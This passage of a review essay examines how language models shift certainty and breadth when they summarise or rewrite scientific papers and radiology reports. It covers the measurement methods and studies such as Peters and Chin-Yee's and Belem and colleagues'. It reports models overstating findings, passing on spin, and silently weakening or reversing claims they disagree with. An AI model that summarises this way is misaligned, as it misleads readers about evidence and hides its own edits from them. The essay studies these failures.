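Pei and Jurgens trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones, on human ratings of certainty from 1 to 6. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63, or 0.57 on a random sample of findings. They also trained it to label certainty separately for six aspects of a finding, such as a number ("Approximately 250 individuals") or the framing of the result ("we suspect"). These labels can distinguish an added "roughly" from a deleted "may". The difference matters because uncertainty about a probability lowered people's overall ratings sharply,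 while uncertainty about a number barely did.

Wührl and colleagues trained classifiers on their own set of human labels, which were noisy, to sort findings into three levels of certainty. The classifiers performed modestly, with an average F1 of 0.53 to 0.59. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, measured causal strength instead of certainty. They reduced the Cardiff scale to four levels: no relation, correlation, conditional cause ("might increase") and direct cause. A press release exaggerates if its main claim is at a higher level than the abstract's, and undersells if it is at a lower one. Their data came from the Cardiff group's coding of 663 pairs.

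Wright and Augenstein tried two ways of automating the comparison. A model that read both sentences together and compared them directly reached an F1 of 0.47 at best. Models that scored each sentence separately, so that the scores could be compared by simple arithmetic, reached 0.57 with a few hundred training examples and 0.61 with several thousand. Wright and Augenstein acknowledge that the test favours separate scoring, because the correct answers also came from comparing levels. The models had the most trouble when one text stated a conditional cause and the other a direct one, as happens when "might increase" becomes "increases".

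Belem and colleagues found that single-sentence scoring can also miss increases in certainty. They had language models make small edits to 400 scientific findings so that each sounded less certain, more certain or equally certain. With a classifier trained on Wührl and colleagues' labels, scores could change by up to 2 points in either direction. They fell by a median of 1.03 for the less certain versions but rose by a median of only 0.04 for the more certain ones.

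These classifiers sort sentences into a few categories, and once a sentence is firmly in the top category, stronger wording can hardly raise its score. Pei and Jurgens's classifier, for instance, gave one finding that used the verb "suggested" a 99.7% probability of being certain, and changing the verb to "strongly support" raised this only to 99.9%. Belem and colleagues suspect that the training data also contained too few examples of this kind of emphasis. Asking a language model to rate one sentence at a time from 0 to 1 worked no better, since it often gave both versions of a sentence the same number.

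Scores also bunch together in ordinary use. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) applied Pei and Jurgens's scorer to paragraphs written by different language models, and the models' averages ranged only from about 4.7 to 4.9 out of 6.

### Comparing the two texts side by side

Belem and colleagues show the source text and its conversion to a model judge, gpt-5.4-mini, and ask which one communicates its main finding more confidently. The judge estimates the difference in certainty, δ = *c*(conversion) − *c*(source), directly, so neither text needs its own certainty score.

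The judge sees the texts labeled only A and B. It writes out its reasoning and then chooses "clearly A", "slightly A", "no clear difference", "slightly B" or "clearly B". The researchers convert the answer to a number from −2 to +2, where a positive number means that the converted text sounds more certain.

Language models can favour a text because of its position, so the judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers agree on the direction but not the strength, the weaker one counts. If they point in opposite directions, the pair counts as a tie.

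Three rates summarise a set of pairs:

- Certainty distortion: CD = (pairs with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (all pairs)
- Inflation: CD↑ = (pairs with δ > 0) ÷ (all pairs)
- Deflation: CD↓ = (pairs with δ < 0) ÷ (all pairs)

CD is the sum of CD↑ and CD↓. If 30 of 100 conversions sound surer than their sources and 15 sound less sure, CD is 45% and inflation is twice as common as deflation. CD measures how often certainty changes, but it counts a slight shift the same as a large one.

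On the edited findings, an early version of the judge, which could answer only "A", "B" or "tie", recognised 99 of 100 softened versions and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But of 100 versions meant to be equally certain, it called nine surer and four less sure, and it gave inconsistent answers on another 25. At that error rate, conversions that all preserved certainty would appear to have a distortion rate of about 13%. Some of those 13 versions may really have changed in certainty, because the researchers who checked a sample of these pairs by hand also had trouble agreeing on them.

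With the final version, between 7% and 18% of pairs in the scientific tasks got conflicting answers, depending on the model and the task. Belem and colleagues gave these pairs to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which labeled half of them ties and failed to resolve about a third. This result supports treating such pairs as ties.

They then compared the judge with human annotators. They recruited 138 online, excluded nine for failing quality checks, and had each of the remaining 129 assess 20 pairs from a set of 240. The annotators agreed poorly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

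The annotators agreed too little for any one person's answers to serve as the standard, so Belem and colleagues compared each annotator with the average of the others, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. The average annotator scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47. The best classifier scored 0.16 lower than the judge (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25).

This makes the judge a reasonable substitute for one more annotator, though 0.47 is only a moderate correlation and the judge can be wrong about individual pairs. In one case, a radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model rewrote this to say it was difficult to determine whether there was any. Both versions leave the question open, but the judge gave the rewrite the highest possible score for added certainty.

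Belem and colleagues also validated the judge only for pairs that express the same underlying claim. A conversion that turns an association into a cause changes the claim, so the validation does not cover it.

### Whole documents and claims that vanish

An abstract or a radiology report contains many claims, and a conversion can merge, reorder or drop them. For whole abstracts, Belem and colleagues' judge lists the claims that appear in both texts, then compares the certainty of each. It marks a claim as "not applicable" if the other text has no counterpart. For radiology reports, where the researchers found claims hard to define, the judge works sentence by sentence.

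This procedure has been tested much less than the comparison of single sentences. Belem and colleagues tested the medical version on 160 pairs with known changes in certainty, but they used the same pairs to improve the judge's instructions. They had no such pairs for abstracts, and no independent annotators checked either version.

Omitted claims have no certainty to compare, so they drop out of the calculation. A model could therefore get a perfect score by deleting every uncertain claim. But counting every omission as a distortion would be unfair, since a summary has to leave things out. Du and colleagues report both the share of source claims that appear in the conversion and the share of those that keep their level of uncertainty. In their worst result, a model kept 33% of the claims, and 34% of those kept their level, so about 11% of the source's claims appeared in the conversion with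 their uncertainty intact.

Some of the claims counted as missing may still be there in other words. The program looks for the same term or for a phrase linked to the same entry in a medical vocabulary. If a model explains a condition to a patient in everyday words that the vocabulary doesn't contain, the program counts the claim as lost. This probably makes plain-language versions look worse than summaries written for doctors.

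### Scoring a claim against the evidence

These methods all compare one wording with another, so they cannot detect overconfidence that was already in the source. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares claims with evidence. It takes a claim from the abstract or introduction of a machine-learning paper, retrieves the relevant passages, tables and figures from the rest of the paper, and scores the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

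The system was built from 10,641 claims in 872 papers. Eight language models scored the claims, first from the paper alone and then with its peer reviewers' comments. To check the scores, two evaluators with doctoral-level expertise rated 30 claims. Their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, which is encouraging, but 30 claims is a small sample.

In a case study, James and colleagues reworded one claim about how a model's internal representations move during training, without changing the evidence. The version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, and a version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, because a formal proof and an observation are different kinds of results.

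Such a score could show whether the study supports a news item's headline, but not who introduced an overstatement. The scale also does not measure understatement, so a conversion that added needless doubt to a solid result could score close to 0, which would count as well stated.

### The coffee example under each method

In the invented coffee example, the abstract "suggests a possible association" and adds a caveat. The news lead says coffee "prevents falls", and the explainer ends by saying it "may keep older people steady by making them more alert". The table shows the verdict each method should give under its rules. The verdicts for the classifiers and the judge are predictions, not actual output.

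| Method | News lead | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Short word list from the study of moral judgment | No change (0 hedges in both texts) | More hedged than the abstract (0 becomes 1) |
| Longer list that includes "suggests" and "possible" | Less hedged (2 becomes 0) | Less hedged (2 becomes 1) |
| Causal strength | Exaggerated: correlation becomes direct cause | Exaggerated: correlation becomes conditional cause |
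| Certainty of the main sentence | Higher | About the same |
| Side-by-side judge | Clearly surer | No clear difference, or slightly surer |
| Claim matching | Association becomes surer; caveat vanishes | Caveat vanishes; claim about alertness has no counterpart |
| Comparison with the evidence | Overstated | Overstated, because nobody measured alertness |

The short list misses every hedge in a carefully hedged sentence from the abstract because it contains "possibly" but not "possible" or "suggests".

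Most of the other methods flag the news lead but give different results for the explainer. Measuring causal strength reveals the explainer's new causal claim only if the program selects the last sentence as the main claim. If it selects "The coffee drinkers fell less often", this method doesn't flag the explainer. Claim matching counts the lost caveat only as a missing claim, which doesn't affect the distortion rate.

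### Why faithfulness scores miss lost hedges

Many automatic checks of a conversion measure how similar it is to its source. One common measure, BERTScore, compares the words of two texts using numerical representations of their meaning in context. Its score was around 82% in all of Du and colleagues' tests, while the share of retained claims that kept their level of uncertainty ranged from 34% to 63%. BERTScore therefore didn't help identify which conversions preserved uncertainty better.

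Changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" may change how a doctor treats the patient, but it hardly affects the measured similarity of the texts, because it removes only one word and the documents in this benchmark average 572 words. Belem and colleagues had a similar result with another similarity measure. Its scores stayed high through five successive rewrites and did not differ systematically between paraphrases and news versions, although the judge found more distortion in the news versions.

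Other checks split a text into small claims and report the share that a source supports. These can catch a lost hedge if the checker treats "may prevent" and "prevents" as different claims. But a converted text with ten claims still scores 90% if it overstates only the one in its headline.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared expressed certainty with two such scores across 15,000 paragraphs and found practically no correlation. This is only weak evidence that certainty needs its own measure, because the models were writing from memory rather than converting a source text, and the certainty scores barely varied, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

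### What low human agreement means for a reported rate

People may still be able to recognise a lost hedge when alpha is only 0.25. When three members of Belem and colleagues' team labelled a sample of the edited findings, their agreement was about 0.74 for findings made more or less certain, but only 0.22 for those meant to stay the same (on a different scale, where 0 is also chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People mostly agree about obvious changes but disagree about subtle ones, which are common in ordinary conversions.

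Training helps annotators agree. Pei and Jurgens gave their annotators an hour of instruction and several practice rounds, kept those who matched the researchers' labels, and reached an alpha of 0.67. But these annotators had learned a shared convention that newspaper readers don't have. The higher figure shows that people can apply a definition consistently, while the lower one is probably closer to how differently untrained readers understand the same sentence.

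Disagreement of this kind can raise the total distortion rate (CD), because if a judge guesses that certainty changed in pairs with no real difference, every guess in either direction adds to it. The gap between CD↑ and CD↓ is less affected, because random errors in the two directions roughly cancel out. A finding that models inflate certainty more often than they deflate it is therefore more reliable than the total rate, although the early judge made nine upward errors and four downward ones, which suggests that its mistakes may lean slightly upward.

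The total also depends on the method and on how large a change has to be to count. For the same news rewrites by five models, Belem and colleagues report distortion rates of 44% to 75% with the judge and 29% to 42% with the classifier trained on Wührl and colleagues' labels. If only the judge's "clearly" answers count, the range is 4% to 16%. The direction of the changes varies less between methods. All five models inflated certainty more often than they deflated it according to the classifier, even though its ceiling should make it miss increases more than decreases. Four of the five did so when only the judge's "clearly" answers were counted.

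## Tests of models summarising research

A plain summary is the simplest conversion to test, because the prompt doesn't specify a new audience, a headline or a lively tone. If the summary still overstates its source, a change of genre can explain little of the overstatement.

The best-known test is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). It checked whether the conclusions in 4,900 summaries from ten models were broader than those in the source texts, but did not measure hedging.

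### Ten models and three kinds of broadening

Most of the summaries (4,300) are of abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 latest research abstracts up to December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four were medical (*The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and four had a broader scope (*Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*). The other 600 summaries are of 100 full articles on clinical studies from the same medical journals. The totals are high because the researchers gave many of the texts to a model several times, with different prompts and settings.

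They looked for three changes. The examples come from summaries by ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

| Change | Source text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about particular people becomes generic | Disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| Past tense becomes present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Caffeinated coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
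| Description becomes advice | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "Government communicators should consider" more formal designs |

A text counted as generalised if its claims about results included at least one generic, present-tense statement or recommendation. Otherwise it counted as restricted.

Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them again. Their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Annotators who judge certainty rarely agree this closely, probably because it is easier to agree about grammar than about how sure a sentence sounds. Peters and Chin-Yee took the source text as the standard and did not try to judge whether the evidence supports the broader claim, which grammar can't show.

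### Results by model

The table shows the results for the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were already generalised. The first two columns of figures come from a simple request to summarise. The last column gives the lowest and highest increase for the models that also received two other prompts.

| Model | Generalised summaries (of 100) | Increase over the abstracts | Range across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
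| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 14 | 14 to 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 30 | 30 to 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | 31 | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 | 45 to 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 | 56 to 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 | 4 to 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 | 26 to 67 |

The paper's most quoted result is that the worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The 26% is for DeepSeek with the simple prompt, and the 73% is for Llama 3.3 with a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies.

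These are net figures. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.3 broadened 71 abstracts and narrowed two. Only 80 abstracts were restricted to begin with, so it broadened almost nine in ten of those it could have.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts, and that GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models did not. But ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, produced only one more generalised summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (41 against 40). The p-value for ChatGPT-4.5, 0.047, also misses the paper's stricter threshold of 0.025 for this analysis. Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to their sources, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of generalised texts.

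The claim that newer models do worse holds within the Llama and Claude families, but in the GPT family the increase grew from 14 to 30 to 45 and then fell to 21 with ChatGPT-4.5. DeepSeek, which the paper counts among the worst of the newer models, did slightly better than Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo when the prompt was simple.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from the multidisciplinary journals, 88 were already generalised, which left the models little to broaden. Among the summaries of these abstracts, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's and 88 of GPT-3.5's were generalised. The study therefore can't show how models treat a cautious abstract in physics or psychology.

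### The human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also used human-written summaries of the 100 full articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service in which medical experts summarise new studies for other clinicians. These summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion in the models' summaries were 6.72 times those in the articles and 4.85 times those in the human summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

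Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If a third of the human summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 71% of the models' summaries were too, which is roughly twice as many. The ratio therefore does not mean "nearly five times as likely", although the paper uses those words.

The pooled figure also combines very different results. Compared with the human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from some form of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, which lowers the pooled figure.

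The choice of human writers matters at least as much. The *Journal Watch* writers know the field, write for readers who would notice an overstatement, and have no discovery to promote. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers have stronger reasons to exaggerate. Given the Cardiff results, a comparison with press releases might have favoured the models. The models were also not told to write for clinicians.

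Two other comparisons with human summaries were more favourable to models. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026), models' scientific summaries of prostate cancer research scored 88.9% for faithfulness, while lay summaries written by experts scored 61.6%. That comparison is loose because the two sets summarise different papers for different readers. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (2026), an exploratory comparison, found about as many errors in models' summaries as in human annotators' summaries. Neither result contradicts Peters and Chin-Yee, who measured the breadth of claims rather than overall errors, but together they make it hard to say that models summarise worse than humans in general.

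News coverage of the study illustrates the point about promotional writers. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describes the conclusions as "inaccurate" in up to 73% of cases, although the researchers found only that they were broader than those in the original texts. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applies the "five times" figure to all 4,900 summaries, although the researchers compared only 600 with human ones.

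### Whether a broader summary is a worse one

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that a summary may be meant to broaden a paper's claims. Abstracts are short and defensive, while readers expect a summary to tell them what a finding means. Researchers also generalise in their own discussion sections, often further than the models did. On this view, the study detects departures from cautious wording but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

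The study's figures make this objection stronger than Grawitch claims. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes by type for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that changed from past to present tense, and the number that became restricted equals the number that changed from present to past. This is unsurprising, because generics are by definition in the present tense. In practice, a text seems to have counted as generalised if it stated even one result in the present tense.

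This would also explain the gap between the two groups of journals. The leading medical journals usually report results in the past tense, while abstracts in *Nature* or *Science* often use the present, as in a gene "controls" something. Some of the difference between models and *Journal Watch* authors may also come from house style.

Some of the published examples of overgeneralisation look harmless. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the population, the comparison and the correlational wording. In the coffee example in the table above, ChatGPT-3.5's summary counted as an overgeneralisation even though it added a hedge by opening with "The results suggest".

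Other examples are serious whatever a summary is for. In an abstract about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The coders recorded a change of tense, but the summary also turned an association into a cause. Another abstract concluded that surgeons could safely and successfully perform a procedure on the veins of patients at risk of losing a leg. DeepSeek's summary described the procedure as "a safe and effective treatment option", but showing that surgeons can perform an operation does not show that it helps patients.

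Llama 3.3's summary of a diabetes trial falls between these cases. The paper's conclusion was that one of two weekly doses of dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. That might reasonably be what a parent wants to read, but a doctor would also want the dose, the duration and the body mass index result.

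Grawitch treats the abstract as the only scientific text used as a standard, but the odds ratio of 6.72 comes from a comparison with full articles, including their discussion sections. Discussions may also be less bold than he assumes. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, while Grawitch's objection depends on the opposite. However, the ratings come from a model and measure how strong the claims are, not how broad.

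Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can make science easier to follow, but argue that somebody who asks only for a summary of a text should get that text's claims. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, offer a more useful standard for deciding which changes matter. They argue that whether readers can recover the missing context matters more than how much a summary removes. By this standard, readers of the surgery summary lose little, but readers of the diabetes summary cannot tell that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

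The study shows that several popular models routinely rewrote restricted findings as general ones. It does not estimate how many of those rewrites would mislead readers. For that, people who know the research would also have to judge whether each broader claim still fits the evidence.

### Newer models

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and OpenAI alone has since released at least six more versions, up to GPT-6-astra. No direct replication on models from 2026 appears to have been published, so the percentages in the table can't be assumed to apply to current chatbots.

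Findings about language models tend to expire. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their fitted trends, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were failures of capability, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations, while those that lasted mostly concerned preferences and judgement. Writing broad summaries looks more like a habit of style than a lack of capability, so it may fade more slowly, but this is a guess.

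Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalisation. He calls the test anecdotal. Its only source text was the paper by Peters and Chin-Yee, an unusual choice because that paper is itself about overgeneralisation.

The closest large test of current systems concerns research reports that draw on many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) took the main conclusions from such reports. They had one model search the cited documents for support and another search them for qualifications and contrary evidence. A model judge then rated each conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5, with 3 or more meaning that the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the evidence. One conclusion, for example, was that a technique "fundamentally resolves"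 a problem, although the cited research found that the technique only reduces it.

Across four sets of questions, between 23% and 32% of the conclusions from two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 3 or more. The range was 45% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more.

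Some of this overstatement arises because the systems open few of the pages they cite. One of the GPT-5.6 versions opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, so neither could have seen most of the limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents, which makes the task more like ordinary summarising. Both models still dropped many of the caveats, and the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell only from 29% to 23% for the GPT model and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet.

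Combining 20 documents is harder than condensing one, so this is not a replication, but it does suggest that current models still have the problem. The Claude models also overstated more often than the GPT models here, which undermines Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to prefer Claude for summaries.

OpenAI's latest models may add unsupported qualifications on some tasks. Liao and colleagues had models revise existing paragraphs. They also had models write new ones from only a list of a paper's methods and results, without mentioning peer review. In the new discussion paragraphs, GPT-6-astra added about one unsupported qualification per 100 words, and GPT-4o added almost none. GPT-4o is one of the three models with the highest rates in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, so repeating that study with GPT-6-astra could well produce different results.

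### Spin in cancer-trial abstracts

Peters and Chin-Yee judge summaries against the source, so their method can't show what happens when the source itself overstates. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Caught in the Web of Words* by giving 22 models abstracts that contain spin.

The test used 30 pairs of abstracts that other researchers had prepared for a study of doctors. One abstract in each pair described a cancer trial that found no significant benefit on its main outcomes but presented the treatment favourably. The other was a version rewritten without the spin, whose length was within 25 words of the original's. Neutral labels such as "treatment A" replaced the names of the drugs.

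In one trial of treatments for advanced breast cancer, the disease progressed at similar rates in both groups. The hazard ratio was 0.92, where 1 means no difference, and its confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14. The conclusion about treatment A changed from "at least as effective as comparator B" in the original abstract to "not more effective" in the rewritten one.

Yun and colleagues first asked each model whether an abstract contained spin. Average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.97 and GPT-4o Mini 0.85, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract.

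The models then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, they scored the version with spin 3.38 points higher than the version without. In the earlier study, the difference was 0.71 points among clinicians and cancer researchers. Spin raised scores more for all 22 models than for the experts, including the models that were good at detecting it.

Some of that difference is reasonable, because the two versions sometimes report different results as well as different conclusions. In one pair, about a method of detecting precancerous changes in the cervix, the abstract with spin reported a one-sided p-value of 0.035 for some of the patients, while the rewritten one reported an overall p-value of 0.143. A careful reader might give those two abstracts different scores. But the experts read the same pairs, so the comparison between models and people is still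 valid.

To see whether spin reaches the public, Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three of the models then rated the treatments from the rewrites alone. They scored treatments 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points higher, depending on the rating model, when the original abstract contained spin. It made little difference which model had done the rewriting.

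This shows that the favourable impression remains after simplification, at least for a model that reads the result. No patients or other lay readers took part, and the three raters are easily swayed by spin, so a sceptical reader might form a less favourable impression from the same summaries.

The effect was smaller in a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. Detection fell to 0.60, and the three raters' differences for the plain-language versions fell to between 0.80 and 1.70 points. Yun and colleagues think the results were weaker because GPT-4o had written the versions without spin for this set. Prompts that mentioned spin reduced its influence on the ratings in the main set.

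The models in this study, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are as dated as those tested by Peters and Chin-Yee, but current systems also show a gap between what they can recognise and what they write. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models 40 research questions that nobody had studied at the time. When asked directly, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Models also overstated what related papers had established, but recognised most of these overstatements when they checked the papers separately. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged better but had larger gaps.

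### Adding overstatement and passing it on

Suppose a summary of the breast cancer trial says that treatment A works at least as well as comparator B. If the model summarised the original abstract, which already makes this claim, a comparison with the source would rate the summary as faithful. The same sentence would overstate what the rewritten abstract says, although readers would get the same impression in both cases.

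Peters and Chin-Yee count only overstatement that the model adds, so a summary that repeats an overblown conclusion passes their test, as do summaries of the 88 multidisciplinary abstracts that were already generalised. Yun and colleagues show that models pass spin on, but say it is unclear whether they also amplify it. The raters' scores rose by about as much for the plain-language versions as for the abstracts, which is consistent with models mostly repeating the spin they receive, as journalists often do.

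Passing on spin could be the larger problem in medicine, because so many sources contain it. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, cite audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. The exact rate is uncertain because reviewers can't always tell spin from a balanced account of several results, as *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026) points out.

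A model given only the abstract can't correct all of this. It may detect that the conclusion doesn't fit a p-value of 0.43, but authors can also create spin by leaving out an outcome that went badly or by presenting a secondary outcome as the main one. Ajdovec and colleagues treat the second case as a matching problem, in which a program compares the outcome a trial was designed to measure with the one reported. The program needs both, and an abstract may contain only one. Thelwall's result also suggests that the abstract isn't enough, because a model without the full text misses the more careful wording in the discussion.

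A model that corrects its source can misrepresent it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model versions on pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which the model would normally accept in one and reject in the other. Every version summarised the document with the claim it would reject less faithfully. The gap ranged from 4 to 32 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims", and some reversed the claim with no note to the reader.

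Such silent corrections are unlikely to remove much spin from trial reports, because the gap almost disappeared on subjects where the models had no firm position, and a model is unlikely to have a firm position on a new cancer drug.

Zahraei and colleagues accept one kind of correction, in which the summary reports the claim as written and adds a clearly separate disclaimer. For the breast cancer trial, the summary would report the authors' conclusion that treatment A was at least as effective, then add that the trial found no significant difference in how soon the disease progressed.

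## Tests of models rewriting the same finding for another audience

Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries without specifying an audience, and they coded how broad the conclusions were, not how certain the wording was. Belem and colleagues measured expressed certainty directly. They asked five language models either to paraphrase single sentences or to rewrite them in another style, such as that of a newspaper. The paraphrases are a baseline because they change the wording but not the audience.

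### The sentences and the prompts

The scientific sentences are 397 findings from papers in fields such as biology, computer science and psychology. For the news task, the researchers told each model to imagine it was a *New York Times* journalist and rewrite the finding as one sentence suitable for publication.

The 800 medical sentences come from 433 chest X-ray reports written at a Boston hospital. Models either paraphrased the sentences or simplified them for patients. Belem and colleagues chose half of them because they sounded uncertain, so the set contains more hedging than ordinary reports.

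The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their audience. For the scientific paraphrases, the researchers told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which forces a model to replace "may" or "suggests" even when the original word is best. For the patient versions, they told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. The news prompt contained neither instruction. Some of the differences in results between tasks may therefore come from the instructions rather than the audience.

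### How often certainty changed

A model judge compared each rewrite with its source. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded surer or less sure.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
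| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The paper's headline figure, that distortion affects up to 75% of outputs, is Gemini's rate for news and counts shifts in both directions. Gemini's version sounded surer than the source in 48.6% of cases and less sure in 26.7%. Most of the shifts were too slight for the judge to call clear.

The lowest rate in the table, 12.5%, may be mostly noise, because it is no higher than the early judge's error rate on pairs meant to be equally certain. The rates for science are far above that error rate.

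Averaged over the five models, certainty changed in 50.6% of the scientific paraphrases and 64.3% of the news versions. Much of the distortion therefore occurs even when the text stays scientific, although the instruction to avoid copying probably raises the scientific figure. The news prompt increased the rate by about 5 percentage points for Llama and almost 27 for Claude Haiku, the smallest and largest increases.

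One finding shows where this difference comes from. The scientists wrote that their studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make certain amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept almost the whole sentence, including that phrase. Claude Haiku began with "Scientists have discovered", which presents the result as settled. Qwen3 also used "discovered" and added "offering new hope for advanced healing therapies", a change of tone that a measure of certainty isn't designed to detect.

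Writing for laypeople doesn't always increase distortion. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when they simplified radiology sentences than when they paraphrased them. This may be due to the prompt's safeguards or to the genre, since an explanation for a patient doesn't have to open with a discovery.

### The direction of the changes

Belem and colleagues divide the number of inflated rewrites by the number of deflated ones. A ratio of 1 means that a model made both changes equally often.

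| Model | Science | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 fit the paper's summary that most models inflate 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflate. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science, but on radiology it inflated three times as often as it deflated. Llama was balanced on science and mostly deflated on radiology.

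Llama may not be an exception. When the researchers repeated the test with a classifier trained on Wührl and colleagues' labels, Llama raised certainty in 11.8% of its radiology paraphrases and lowered it in 1.2%. That classifier is poor at detecting increases, which can't explain why it found so many more increases than decreases. But it was trained on scientific findings, so it too may be unreliable on X-ray reports.

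A model that wrote everything with the same moderate confidence would make hedged sentences sound surer and firm ones less sure. To check for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the sources by certainty and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. On science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most hedged findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the firmest. Because the two quarters are the same size, a tendency towards moderate confidence would not by itself make increases more common than decreases.

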